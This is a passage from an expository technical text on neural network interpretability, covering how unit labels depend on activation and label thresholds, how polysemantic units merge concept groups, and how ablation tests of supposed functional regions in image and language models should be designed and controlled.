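La Rosa and colleagues developed Clustered Compositional Explanations to describe a unit at every activation level. The method uses k-means to divide a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and finds the best compositional label for each. They chose five because more ranges mostly repeated the same labels.

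All columns of the table except the last show results for ResNet-18, whose units have a ReLU at the output. The last column comes from DenseNet-161, where the layer has no ReLU, so activations can be negative. An "unspecialised" range is one whose label the researchers consider meaningless.

| Range | Average IoU, ResNet-18 | Unspecialised, ResNet-18 | Unspecialised, DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
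| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 5% |

The lowest range in ResNet-18 has the best scores and the least informative labels. The same few labels, such as "black OR blue OR grey" and "black OR blue OR sky", recur across many units. La Rosa and colleagues also applied the method to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and it produced labels of this kind in all five ranges. They therefore call them default labels, which the search returns when activations have no particular relation to the concepts.

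A short calculation shows why. If a mask is scattered at random, the share of pixels that it has in common with a concept is about q × f, so its score is about

IoU ≈ qf / (q + f − qf)

This rises with f, so a search for the highest score will choose the label that covers the most pixels. Joining several common colours with OR easily covers a large area. If the mask covers a third of the pixels and the label covers half, the score is already 0.25.

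The same formula shows why the two thresholds have to be set together. A random mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels scores at most 0.005, far below the label threshold of 0.04. If the mask covers 5% of the pixels, it passes with any label that covers more than a sixth of them. If it covers 20%, the label needs to cover only about 5%. Someone who lowers the activation threshold and keeps the label threshold at 0.04 may therefore end up labelling noise.

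In DenseNet-161, only the middle range is mostly unspecialised. It contains the activations close to zero, as the lowest range does in ResNet-18. In both networks, activations near zero usually have no specific label, while those further from zero often have one, including negative activations in DenseNet-161.

The researchers often found what they call progressive specialisation in units with a ReLU, at activations above the unspecialised ranges. Lower activations matched general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched more specific objects. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. The lower activations also tended to lie around the object that produced the higher ones, so a mask of both covers the object and its surroundings.

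Language models may have a similar structure. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of a neuron's activation, and that these ranges overlap less in the neurons most relevant to those concepts.

The weaker activations also matter to the network's output. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the top 0.5% of activations, 12.9% of predictions changed. Masking the lowest of their five activation ranges changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any one of the other four changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. A label based on the top 0.5% therefore leaves out activations that the network uses. These figures don't measure the importance of a single activation, because the ranges contain different numbers of activations.

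### Alternatives to IoU

IoU combines two simpler measures. Activation coverage is the share of the mask that lies on the concept, and detection accuracy is the share of the concept that lies under the mask. For concept A in the example above, activation coverage is 60% and detection accuracy is 15%.

Choosing labels by activation coverage or detection accuracy alone works badly. La Rosa's thesis finds that activation coverage leads to default labels made of colours, since a label that covers almost everything also covers the mask. When La Rosa used detection accuracy to choose labels for the five ranges, average detection accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.68, but IoU fell from 0.15 to 0.01 and activation coverage from 0.37 to 0.01. A very rare concept can get a perfect detection accuracy if the unit happens to be active on its few examples, even though it accounts for almost none of the unit's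 activity.

This fits the sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, which recall and precision both failed. Activation coverage and detection accuracy are pixel versions of those two metrics.

Detection accuracy may still help to decide how long a label should be. Makinwa and colleagues measure it in images instead of pixels, as the share of images fitting the label in which the unit's mask overlaps the labelled area. They compared single-concept labels with three-concept labels on four networks. The longer label had the higher IoU for at least 99.8% of units and the higher detection accuracy for 43% to 61%, depending on the network.

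The researchers still chose labels by IoU, but then stopped adding concepts to a label once detection accuracy no longer improved. With this rule, 245 of 512 units in ResNet-18 kept a single concept. The researchers inspected these concepts and judged that 179 of them summed up the longer label the unit would otherwise have received. The rule replaces a fixed maximum length but still depends on the activation threshold.

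Another option is to subtract the overlap expected by chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe a variant of IoU, by Harth, that does this:

(overlap − r × chance overlap) / combined area

The chance overlap is the overlap a randomly scattered mask of the same size would have with the concept, and r sets how much of it to subtract. With r = 1, a random mask scores about zero however large it is, which removes the advantage of default labels. Harth used the variant to reduce the number of labels that cover the whole image. The variant doesn't remove the ceiling, so a small mask still can't score well against a large concept.

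Correlation and the area under the precision-recall curve, which both passed the sanity checks, need no activation threshold. However, a single score for the whole activation range can hide the fact that a unit matches one concept at high activations and another at moderate ones. Both measures also still require a label threshold.

### Sweeping both thresholds

Since no setting is right for every unit and concept, a map should come with a sweep of both thresholds:

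1. Save every unit's score for every concept, not just the winner. Trying another label threshold then takes no further computation.

2. Label the units again at several activation thresholds, such as the top 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

3. At each one, label an untrained copy of the network too, and choose label thresholds that nearly all of its units fail to reach.

4. Form the groups at every combination of settings, and count how many pairs of units stay together.

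For the ten units, the ADE20k map has 12 pairs of units in the same group at a label threshold of 0.04, 8 at 0.05, 3 at 0.07 and none at 0.08. The Pascal map has 9 pairs at each of these thresholds. The ADE20k grouping therefore depends much more on the threshold, which a reader couldn't tell from the maps at 0.04 alone.

Changes of label need more interpretation. If a unit's label changes from "car" to "street" as the range widens, the unit may respond weakly to the cars' surroundings, and the map could give both labels with their ranges. If the label changes from "car" to "black OR grey", the wider range has probably added activations with no specific meaning, so the label from the narrower range is more reliable.

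The same kind of sweep is useful when researchers define a region as the top percentage of units for a task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tasks from the same domain shared a larger proportion of their top neurons than tasks from different domains. The proportion was 5.4 times as large for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as large for the top 5%.

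The published map can then show the settings at which each named group exists and how many units it has at each setting. In the ADE20k example, the entry for furniture and appliances would show five units at 0.04, four at 0.05, three at 0.07 and no group at 0.08.

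## Units that respond to several concepts

Even with well-chosen thresholds, one label describes only part of what a polysemantic unit does. If a unit responds to two concepts, researchers have to put it in one of the two groups, put it in both, or merge the groups, and each choice gives a different map.

### Three units and two concepts

Suppose that in an image network, unit A responds to dogs, unit C responds to wheels, and unit B responds to both.

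| Rule | Resulting groups | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Give each unit one label | Dog: A, B. Wheel: C | The wheel group lacks B |
| Join any units that share a concept | A, B, C | A and C have nothing in common |
| Let groups overlap | Dog: A, B. Wheel: B, C | The regions are no longer separate |

Suppose also that each unit outputs 2 for any concept it responds to, and that later layers recognise dogs from A + B and wheels from B + C. Each concept then gives a total of 4. With one label per unit, switching off the wheel group removes only C, so wheels still give a total of 2. With overlapping groups, switching off the wheel group reduces the wheel total to 0 but also halves the dog total. Switching off the merged group removes both concepts. Switching off units can't remove wheels completely without affecting dogs, because the network uses B for both.

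B could also have its own group, "dog and wheel". But 200 concepts can form 19,900 pairs, so a map made this way would have many groups with only one unit.

Clustering by average position can put such a unit in a group where it doesn't belong. In the earlier k-means example, poodle was at (1, 0), husky at (0.8, 0.6), wolf at (0.6, 0.8) and snow at (0, 1). If half of a unit's top images show poodles and the other half show snow, its average position is (0.5, 0.5). That is closer to husky and wolf than to poodle or snow, so the algorithm could group it with the husky and wolf units even though it responds to neither concept. NeurFlow avoids this by clustering facets instead of whole units.

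### How merging spreads

Joining units that share a concept does little harm with three units, but in a large layer it can merge most of the map into one group. In a simple model, each of K concepts is a point, and each two-concept unit is a link between two points chosen at random. Units with one concept add no links, so their number doesn't affect the merging.

If there are M two-concept units, each concept has an average of c = 2M/K links, because every link has two ends. Start from one concept and follow its links. They lead to about c other concepts, each of which leads to about c more, so the expected size of the group is roughly

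1 + c + c² + c³ + …

If c is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − c). For example, with 200 concepts and 50 two-concept units, c is 0.5 and a typical concept is in a group of about two. If c is above 1, each step reaches more concepts than the last, and the group can keep growing until few new concepts are left. c equals 1 when M = K/2, meaning there are half as many two-concept units as concepts.

We can also work out how large the group becomes. Let S be the share of concepts in it. A concept stays outside only if none of its links leads into the group. With an average of c links, each of which leads into the group with probability S, the chance of this is e^(−cS). So

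1 − S = e^(−cS)

For 200 concepts and 200 two-concept units, c is 2 and the solution is S ≈ 0.80, since e^(−1.6) is about 0.20.

| Two-concept units | Average links per concept | Share of the 200 concepts in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | A few concepts |
| 120 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 150 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 200 | 2 | 80% |
| 300 | 3 | 94% |

The formula is exact only for a very large number of concepts, so with 200 the results would vary somewhat from one random draw to another. The layer of ResNet-50 that Dreyer and colleagues labelled has 2,048 units, so 200 units are about 10% of it. A map could therefore merge almost completely even if 90% of the units had a single clear meaning.

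The threshold falls when units have more concepts. If each unit has m concepts, the threshold is K/(m(m − 1)), because each concept belongs to mM/K units on average and each of those units links it to m − 1 other concepts. With 200 concepts, the threshold is about 33 units if each has three concepts, or 10 if each has five.

The assumption of random pairs matters a great deal. If units mostly combine related concepts, such as dogs and wolves, many links stay within the same family of concepts. Suppose the 200 concepts form 20 families of ten, and no unit links different families. No group can have more than ten concepts, however many units there are. But once the concepts within each family are all connected, each family acts as a single point. About ten units that link random pairs of families are then enough for a large group to start forming, and 20 would join roughly 80% of the families.

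Concepts merge into large groups more easily when many units respond to the same concept. If 50 units each respond to "dog" and one other concept chosen at random, they join about 45 concepts into one group. If each unit instead responded to a random pair of concepts, most of the groups would be tiny.

Some evidence suggests that related concepts share units more often than they would by chance. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* compares the 30% of entries in a GPT-2 layer that were most active on positive film reviews with the 30% that were most active on negative ones. The two sets overlapped by more than 60%, compared with about 30% for random selections. But some entries may have large activations on all text, so the overlap doesn't show that the shared entries represent both classes.

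A stricter rule, which joins two concepts only if at least two units respond to both, prevents most accidental merging. With 200 units that each respond to two random concepts, there are 19,900 pairs of units, and each pair has a 1 in 19,900 chance of linking the same two concepts. We would expect about one merger by chance. If a real layer had many more, that would suggest that the merged concepts are related.

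### Detecting polysemantic units

How much merging to expect depends on how many polysemantic units there are, which is hard to measure. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score each channel of an image network as follows:

1. Find the 50 image patches that most activate the channel, and turn each into a list of numbers with CLIP.

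2. Divide the patches into two, three, four or five clusters, keeping the number that separates them best (the highest silhouette score).

3. Measure how closely the clusters match the class labels of the images.

4. Compare each cluster's average with a list of text prompts, and record how far the best match is ahead of the runner-up.

5. Compare the scores from steps 2 to 4 with scores for randomised data. Convert each to a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is the chance level, and multiply the three.

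A channel at chance level on all three scores gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. In the last block of ResNet-50, most high-scoring channels had two or three clusters. One of these channels was split almost evenly between column-like shapes and foliage. However, the search only tries two to five clusters, so it could not have found a channel with one facet or more than five.

The rankings also depend heavily on the settings. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the original, although the 40 patches should all be among the 50. With 10 patches, the correlation was 0.21. They repeated step 4 for 200 channels with a different CLIP text encoder, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the old ones. The index may show a difference between large sets of channels, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular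 channel is polysemantic.

The design also has problems. Gupta and Kumar describe randomising the data for the silhouette score by rotating all of a channel's patches together in CLIP's space. A rotation preserves every distance, so it should leave the score unchanged. Yet they report that the score perfectly separated real channels in the last block from randomised ones, which the procedure as described can't explain. Step 4 also never compares the clusters with each other, so a dog channel whose patches fell into clusters of poodles and terriers could score highly at every step.

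Whether such a channel is polysemantic depends on how specific the concepts are. Dravid and colleagues point out that a unit active on cats and dogs has one concept at the level of mammals but two at the level of species. The level chosen also affects the merging calculation, because this unit adds a link if the concept list has "cat" and "dog", but not if it has only "mammal".

Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether a single visual feature explained the images that most activated a unit. GPT-5.4 judged a smaller share of units to have a single concept as the number of images rose from 2 to 50, though the share began to level off at around 20 images. We would expect this decline if extra images reveal extra concepts. For example, if a second concept accounts for 10% of a unit's strong responses, five random images would miss it 59% of the time and 20 would miss it 12% of the time.

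To check the method, GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate a unit. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests its descriptions were informative, but the check doesn't directly test its judgements about how many concepts a unit has.

### Larger networks

Dravid and colleagues mainly wanted to know how units change as networks grow. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", which are units whose activations match those of a unit in a separately trained network. Two units match only if each is the other's closest counterpart, measured by correlation over the same inputs.

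The number of Rosetta Neurons grew roughly as the total number of units to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many units would have about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share would fall by 60%. In larger image networks, GPT-5.4 judged that more of the Rosetta Neurons, but fewer of the other units, responded to a single concept. A larger network may therefore have more units with clear labels, while the other units, a growing majority, become harder to label.

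Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which concepts compete for a limited number of units. Giving an important concept its own unit improves the network's predictions most, so important concepts get their own units first and less important ones remain mixed together. If the importance of the concept ranked r falls as r^(−β), with β above 1, the number of concepts with their own unit in a network of N units grows as N^(1/β), which is slower than the network grows.

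Two units with the same label can respond very differently. Dravid and colleagues tested two units in one layer of a language model, only one of which was a Rosetta Neuron. A language model had described the top examples of both as related to JavaScript. The researchers used each unit to pick out JavaScript from code in six programming languages. The Rosetta Neuron scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the other unit scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The lower-scoring unit was also active on other web languages such as PHP. A map based on top examples would put both units in a "JavaScript" group.

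### Several labels per unit

The most direct remedy is to give a unit more than one label. Ji and colleagues do this in SIEVE, their method of checking labels on generated pictures:

1. Keep only units with a clear preference, meaning that the activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times the median.

2. Take a unit's 20 most activating images, crop each to the most active part, and cluster the crops.

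3. Label each cluster with the two concepts that CLIP matches best.

4. Discard the concepts whose generated pictures rarely activate the unit strongly.

SIEVE gave two distinct descriptions of one unit in a vision transformer, while the methods it was compared with gave only one. The 86% average activation rate mentioned earlier needs some qualification, because Ji and colleagues drop every label whose rate is below the average for all labels and then average the rest. If four labels had rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 20%, the average would rise from 55% to 85% without any label becoming more accurate. Without the verification step, SIEVE's average was 73%. CLIP-Dissect's was 58%, but it also labelled the units that SIEVE leaves out.

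Discarding labels can also hide a real second concept. A generated picture counts only if it activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the probe images do. If a unit responds strongly to skis and moderately to dogs, pictures of dogs may never reach that level.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) use a similar approach for language models. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, divide them into five clusters, and have a language model describe each cluster. For one GPT-2 XL unit that OpenAI had marked as possibly having a single meaning, the descriptions covered quantities, personal experiences and words like "a" and "an".

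A description's score is the probability that a text generated to fit it activates the unit more than an ordinary text does. Chance level is 0.5.

| Descriptions of GPT-2 XL units | Score |
|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 |
| OpenAI's single description | 0.64 |
| Descriptions taken from other units, best of five | 0.65 |
| Descriptions taken from other units, average of five | 0.52 |

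The best of five PRISM descriptions scored much higher than OpenAI's single one, but choosing the best of five gives PRISM an advantage. Even descriptions taken from other units scored 0.65 when the best of five was chosen. The average PRISM description was about as good as OpenAI's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average was only 0.52, so many of the extra descriptions may not describe anything the unit reliably responds to. On a map, each such description would put the unit in a wrong group and might add a false link.

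Kopf and colleagues also measure how polysemantic a unit is by how much its five descriptions differ in meaning. They found no consistent change with depth, whereas Gupta and Kumar found higher scores in the last block of ResNet-50 than in the one before. The two studies used different networks and measures, so it is unclear whether their findings conflict.

### Weighted sums of concepts

A list of labels doesn't show which concept matters most to the unit. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, instead predict a unit's activation by adding up concepts with different weights. Unit B from the earlier example would be

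activation = 2 × dog + 2 × wheel

where "dog" and "wheel" are the probabilities that the picture shows each thing. Unlike a logical label such as "dog OR wheel", the formula predicts a higher activation when both are present. The method can use up to ten concepts per unit, and adds another only if it improves the prediction enough.

Oikarinen and Weng use the whole range of a unit's activations because the few images that activate it most account for little of its influence. When they switched off the channels of ResNet-50 one at a time, the 0.03% of images with the highest activations accounted for an average of 0.26% of a channel's effect on the predictions. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

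In the last block of ResNet-50, unit 136 responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs. Methods that rely on the most strongly activating images missed the dogs. These concepts may be related, since photographs of dog sleds contain both dogs and sleds.

On new images, the predicted activations for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's single labels. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation (0.38 squared). Oikarinen and Weng also replaced each channel's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's predictions. The formulas scored 0.07, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for using the channel's average activation, so the descriptions miss most of what these channels contribute.

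The weights also leave open how to group the units. For dog and wheel, A has weights (1, 0), B has (1, 1) and C has (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.71 between A and B and between B and C, and 0 between A and C. A rule that joins units with a similarity above 0.7 puts all three in one group, because A and C each join B, while a rule that requires 0.75 leaves them all separate.

### Activation ranges

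If a unit activates at different levels for different concepts, one can assign each concept a range of the unit's activations instead of the whole unit. Suppose unit B outputs about 2 for dogs and about 8 for wheels. The wheel group could then contain unit C and the upper range of B, and switching off the group would leave B's response to dogs intact.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* tests this idea on entries in the list of numbers that a language model holds for each token. For each concept, the method calculates the mean and standard deviation of an entry's activations, then sets the entry to zero only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost in classifying texts. The encyclopedia task has 14 classes and the news task has four.

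| Model and task | Target class, whole entry off | Target class, range off | Other classes, whole entry off | Other classes, range off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

In GPT-2, which had extra training on these tasks, switching off ranges removed the target class almost as well as switching off whole entries, with much less damage to the other classes. In Llama, which had no such training, the damage was smaller than before but still severe.

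Such wide ranges are likely to overlap. Suppose two concepts produce bell-shaped distributions of activations with the same standard deviation. If the means are two standard deviations apart, the range for one concept contains 69% of the other's activations. At three standard deviations, it contains 31%, and the share falls below 1% only when the means are almost five apart. A narrower range would reduce the overlap but miss more of the target concept's activations.

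### Learned features

Replacing units with learned features can reduce the problem, and Patel and colleagues' pipeline grouped a much larger share of transcoder features than of neurons. But features can have several meanings too. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that switching off a sparse autoencoder feature only within a range of its activation values also did less damage to other concepts than switching it off entirely.

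A feature with more consistent descriptions may not be easier to describe accurately. Among the models that Kopf and colleagues tested, the sparse autoencoder features of a Gemma model had the most similar descriptions within each set of five. Yet the best description of each feature scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.85 for the GPT-2 XL units and 0.71 for the Llama units. The features and units came from different models, so these scores don't show that features are harder to describe in general, but they suggest that feature descriptions should be checked as carefully as unit descriptions.

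### The same picture drawn by different units

Polysemantic units sometimes result from how a network learned rather than from a shortage of units. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of them. No one had to set a target picture in advance.

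Each network draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. There are few enough possible inputs to run them all and show each unit's activations as a picture, which reveals everything the unit does without relying on a probe dataset or top examples.

To make the other network, Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved one as a standard layered network that performs the same calculation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the evolved picture. For a picture of a skull, the results looked identical, but the units did not:

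| | Evolved network | Gradient-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Appears in early layers and persists | Appears only in the output |
| Patterns in the units | Overall shape, eyes, nose, mouth | Irregular patches with little resemblance to a skull |
| Effect of changing one weight | Often a coherent change, such as opening the mouth | Distortion of the skull |

Both networks had the same architecture, so the gradient-trained one had enough units for the more orderly solution, but its training didn't produce it. A network's performance is therefore a poor guide to how well its units can be labelled.

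Kumar and colleagues call the disorder a "fractured entangled representation". It is entangled because parts of the network that should be independent affect each other, much as switching off the wheel units affects dogs in the example of A, B and C. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, which is one way units can share a label without working together.

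The clean concepts might still exist in the gradient-trained network along directions that combine several units. Kumar and colleagues think this unlikely, because the units contain so many fine, irregular patterns. They also examined a different set of directions and found similar irregularity.

Whether the result applies to large models is much less certain. These networks are tiny, each draws one picture, and the comparison relies heavily on judging patterns by eye. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 added up pens and pencils correctly in three out of three trials but failed each time with the same numbers of farm birds, which they offer as a possible sign of fracture in a language model. However, GPT-3 is an old model, and wrong answers alone can't show which units produced them.

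*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find more orderly solutions to these picture tasks within a narrow range of network depths and numbers of connections. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training goal instead. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the first network's activations, and rewarded the first for making this easy. The first network drew almost the same butterfly as a network trained normally, but its units followed the butterfly's structure more closely.

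More orderly units may also make a network easier to change. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks on a variation of part of a picture and then back on the original. The evolved networks damaged the rest of the picture substantially less than the gradient-trained ones did. A simpler case shows why. The function |x| is the sum of ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so a network can calculate

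k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

with k = 1. Training it on positive numbers to make the line steeper can raise k, which changes both sides together, and training it back can restore both. A network with separate weights for each side has no such link. But the advantage depends on the change fitting the network's structure. Lehman and Stanley found that even a symmetrical change could break the symmetry if the new slope was too far from the old one.

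## Testing a region by switching its units off

A group can contain the same units whatever concept list and threshold are used, and still have no function in the network. The most direct test is to switch the units off. However, removing almost any large set of units does some damage, so a drop in performance is weak evidence unless it is compared with the effects of removing other sets and the effects on other tasks.

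### Designing the test

Suppose someone claims that 500 units in a language model form its arithmetic region, and that switching them off lowers accuracy on arithmetic by 20 percentage points. The units may do arithmetic. But losing any 500 units might have had the same effect, or these units might do something that every task needs. Here are some invented results that would count against both alternatives:

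| Units switched off | Points lost in arithmetic | Points lost in grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed arithmetic region | 20 | 4 |
| Random units | 6 | 5 |
| Units selected for grammar | 5 | 18 |

Switching off the region lowers the arithmetic score by 14 points more than switching off random units, and does no extra damage to grammar. The grammar units are a stricter comparison than the random ones, because units selected for any job tend to be more influential than average. If switching off the grammar units had also lowered the arithmetic score by 20 points, the claimed region would just be one of several sets of important units.

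Researchers call it a double dissociation when switching off one region hurts arithmetic more than grammar, and switching off another hurts grammar more than arithmetic. Testing only the arithmetic region gives weaker evidence, because arithmetic might be easier to disrupt than grammar.

The random units should match the region in number, layer and activation size. Layer matters because some layers are fragile throughout. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that removing any five attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) from the first layer of some models was destructive. Activation size matters because setting an activation of 20 to zero usually disturbs the next layer more than setting an activation of 1 to zero.

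Switching off a single random set could do unusually little harm, so the test needs many random sets. For each of four models, *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compares the selected attention heads with 100 random sets, and none of the 400 sets had as large an effect. A region no different from random sets would have a larger effect than all 100 about 1% of the time by chance, compared with 25% of the time if there were only three.

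The difference from random units is safer to report than the ratio. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* gives one effect as 34 times the random average, but that average was only −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.1. If the average had been −0.1 points, the same effect would have been 170 times the random average.

It also helps to decide in advance what counts as passing. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets three conditions for learned features that seem to detect ungrammatical sentences. Removing them must affect ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features does, and it must have almost no effect on grammatical sentences. The difference between these two effects must also be larger than it is for random features.

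Finally, the test should cover several region sizes. Switching off a small set of units may have no effect because other units can perform the same function, while switching off a very large set may break the model whichever units it contains. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also recommends controls that lower general performance by the same amount as the region does. Any remaining difference on the target task is then harder to attribute to general damage.

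### Zero, average or borrowed activations

The method used to switch units off can change which ones seem important. Suppose that unit A always outputs between 9.9 and 10.1, while unit B outputs 2 when the text contains a number and 0 otherwise. Setting both outputs to zero changes A's by about 10 and B's by at most 2, so A may seem more important. If 10% of texts contain a number, B's average is 0.2. Replacing each output with its average changes A's by at most 0.2 but B's by 1.8 when the text contains a number, so B may seem more important on those texts.

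| Replace the activation with | Change in unit A | Change in unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | About 10 on every text | 2 on texts with numbers, 0 on others |
| The unit's average | At most 0.1 | 1.8 on texts with numbers, 0.2 on others |

Unit A carries almost no information about the text, but later layers have learned weights that depend on its value being near 10. Setting A to zero could therefore do far more damage than removing B, which does carry information.

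Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, caution against zero ablation for this reason. Replacing activations with their averages is less harmful, but real text may still never produce that combination of averages.

Some researchers prefer activation patching to switching units off. It replaces a unit's activation with its activation on a similar input. For example, one could replace activations on "86 + 15" with those from "86 + 16". This tests whether the units encode what differs between the two problems, but it misses units that do the same thing in both, such as those that recognise the plus sign.

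All three methods test whether units are necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, one can keep them and replace everything else, as Cao and colleagues did when they masked all but NeurFlow's chosen units. Hanna and colleagues score such a test as

faithfulness = (kept part − fully replaced) / (whole model − fully replaced)

where each term is the performance of that version of the model. If the whole model scores 0.9, the fully replaced one 0.1 and the kept part 0.78, the faithfulness is 0.68/0.8, or 0.85. A region could be necessary and still score close to zero, because it may depend on units outside it.

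### Labelled image units

Early ablation studies showed that the choice of task matters as much as the choice of units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit from an image network rarely changed overall accuracy much, but clearly lowered accuracy on some classes. The study summarises each unit by the largest drop in accuracy that removing it causes in any class. With hundreds of classes, accuracy on at least one will usually drop a little by chance, so this measure also needs a random comparison.

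Bau and colleagues tested sets of units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network, which has 512. They removed units one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy fell for a given class. For ski resorts, the top four had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole sets and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes (guessing would score 50%):

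| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units were therefore necessary for recognising ski resorts, and nearly sufficient within that layer, while the other classes hardly depended on them. The pattern held across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

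This experiment is strong evidence that a few units matter for each class, but it doesn't test a region chosen by its labels. Bau and colleagues chose the units by their measured effect and read the labels afterwards. Choosing every unit labelled "snow" or "mountain" might have produced a different set.

Their experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches comes closer, because they chose the units by label. Switching off 20 "tree" units removed more than half of the tree area from the pictures and left other objects intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the network filled in the building. They could also add doors by activating 20 "door" units, but only in plausible places, such as where a window had been, and not in the sky.

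Labels may be a better guide to what a unit does in a generator than in a classifier. The researchers labelled the generator's units by comparing their activity with the finished picture, which the units help to produce, whereas a classifier's labels describe the input picture.

### Regions chosen by contrast

Brain researchers find the areas involved in language by scanning people while they read sentences and then while they read lists of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences make up the language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, first released in 2024, applied this method to large language models (LLMs):

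1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.

2. Record the size of every entry in the list of numbers that each layer passes on. These entries serve as the units here, in place of MLP neurons. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, or 131,072 in total.

3. Rank the units by how reliably they respond more to sentences, and call the top 1% the language network. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 1,310 units.

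The ranking uses a t-value, which divides the difference between the two average responses by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average response to one kind of text, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of texts. Suppose one unit averages 1.0 on sentences and 0.8 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for both. Its t-value is 11. Another unit averages 5 and 4, with a standard deviation of 3 for both, and its t-value is 3.7. The first unit ranks higher because its responses vary less, even though its two averages are closer together.

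The researchers removed between 0.125% and 1% of the units in each of ten models by setting them to zero. Removing even the smallest set clearly lowered scores on three language tests, while removing random sets of the same size had little effect. With the top 1% removed, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but with random units removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog".

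Such nonsense might mean that the model has lost its grammar, or that it has stopped working altogether. Tasks that don't involve language would help to tell these apart, but a language model receives almost every task as text. The method was also less successful for other abilities, finding regions for demanding reasoning in only three of the ten models and for theory of mind (working out what other people believe or want) in four.

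### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues argue that the language result might come from a few outlier units. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even storing these values less precisely can ruin a model's performance. If the contrast had selected such units, setting them to zero would break the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

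Large activations don't raise a t-value by themselves. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies the difference between its mean activations and the standard deviations by 20, so t stays the same. An outlier unit would enter the region only if it also responded reliably more to sentences than to non-words.

But a few such units could be enough to break the model. The random sets would not reveal this, because AlKhamissi and colleagues drew them from units outside the region, which excluded any outliers inside it. Answering the objection would require repeating the test with the outliers left out of the region, or comparing the region with random units that have equally large activations.

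### Low-activation units and the wrong region

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the contrast method more strictly on 11 language models and five models that also take images as input. For theory of mind, it contrasted ten stories about a person with an outdated belief with ten about an outdated photograph, and for mathematics, hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic.

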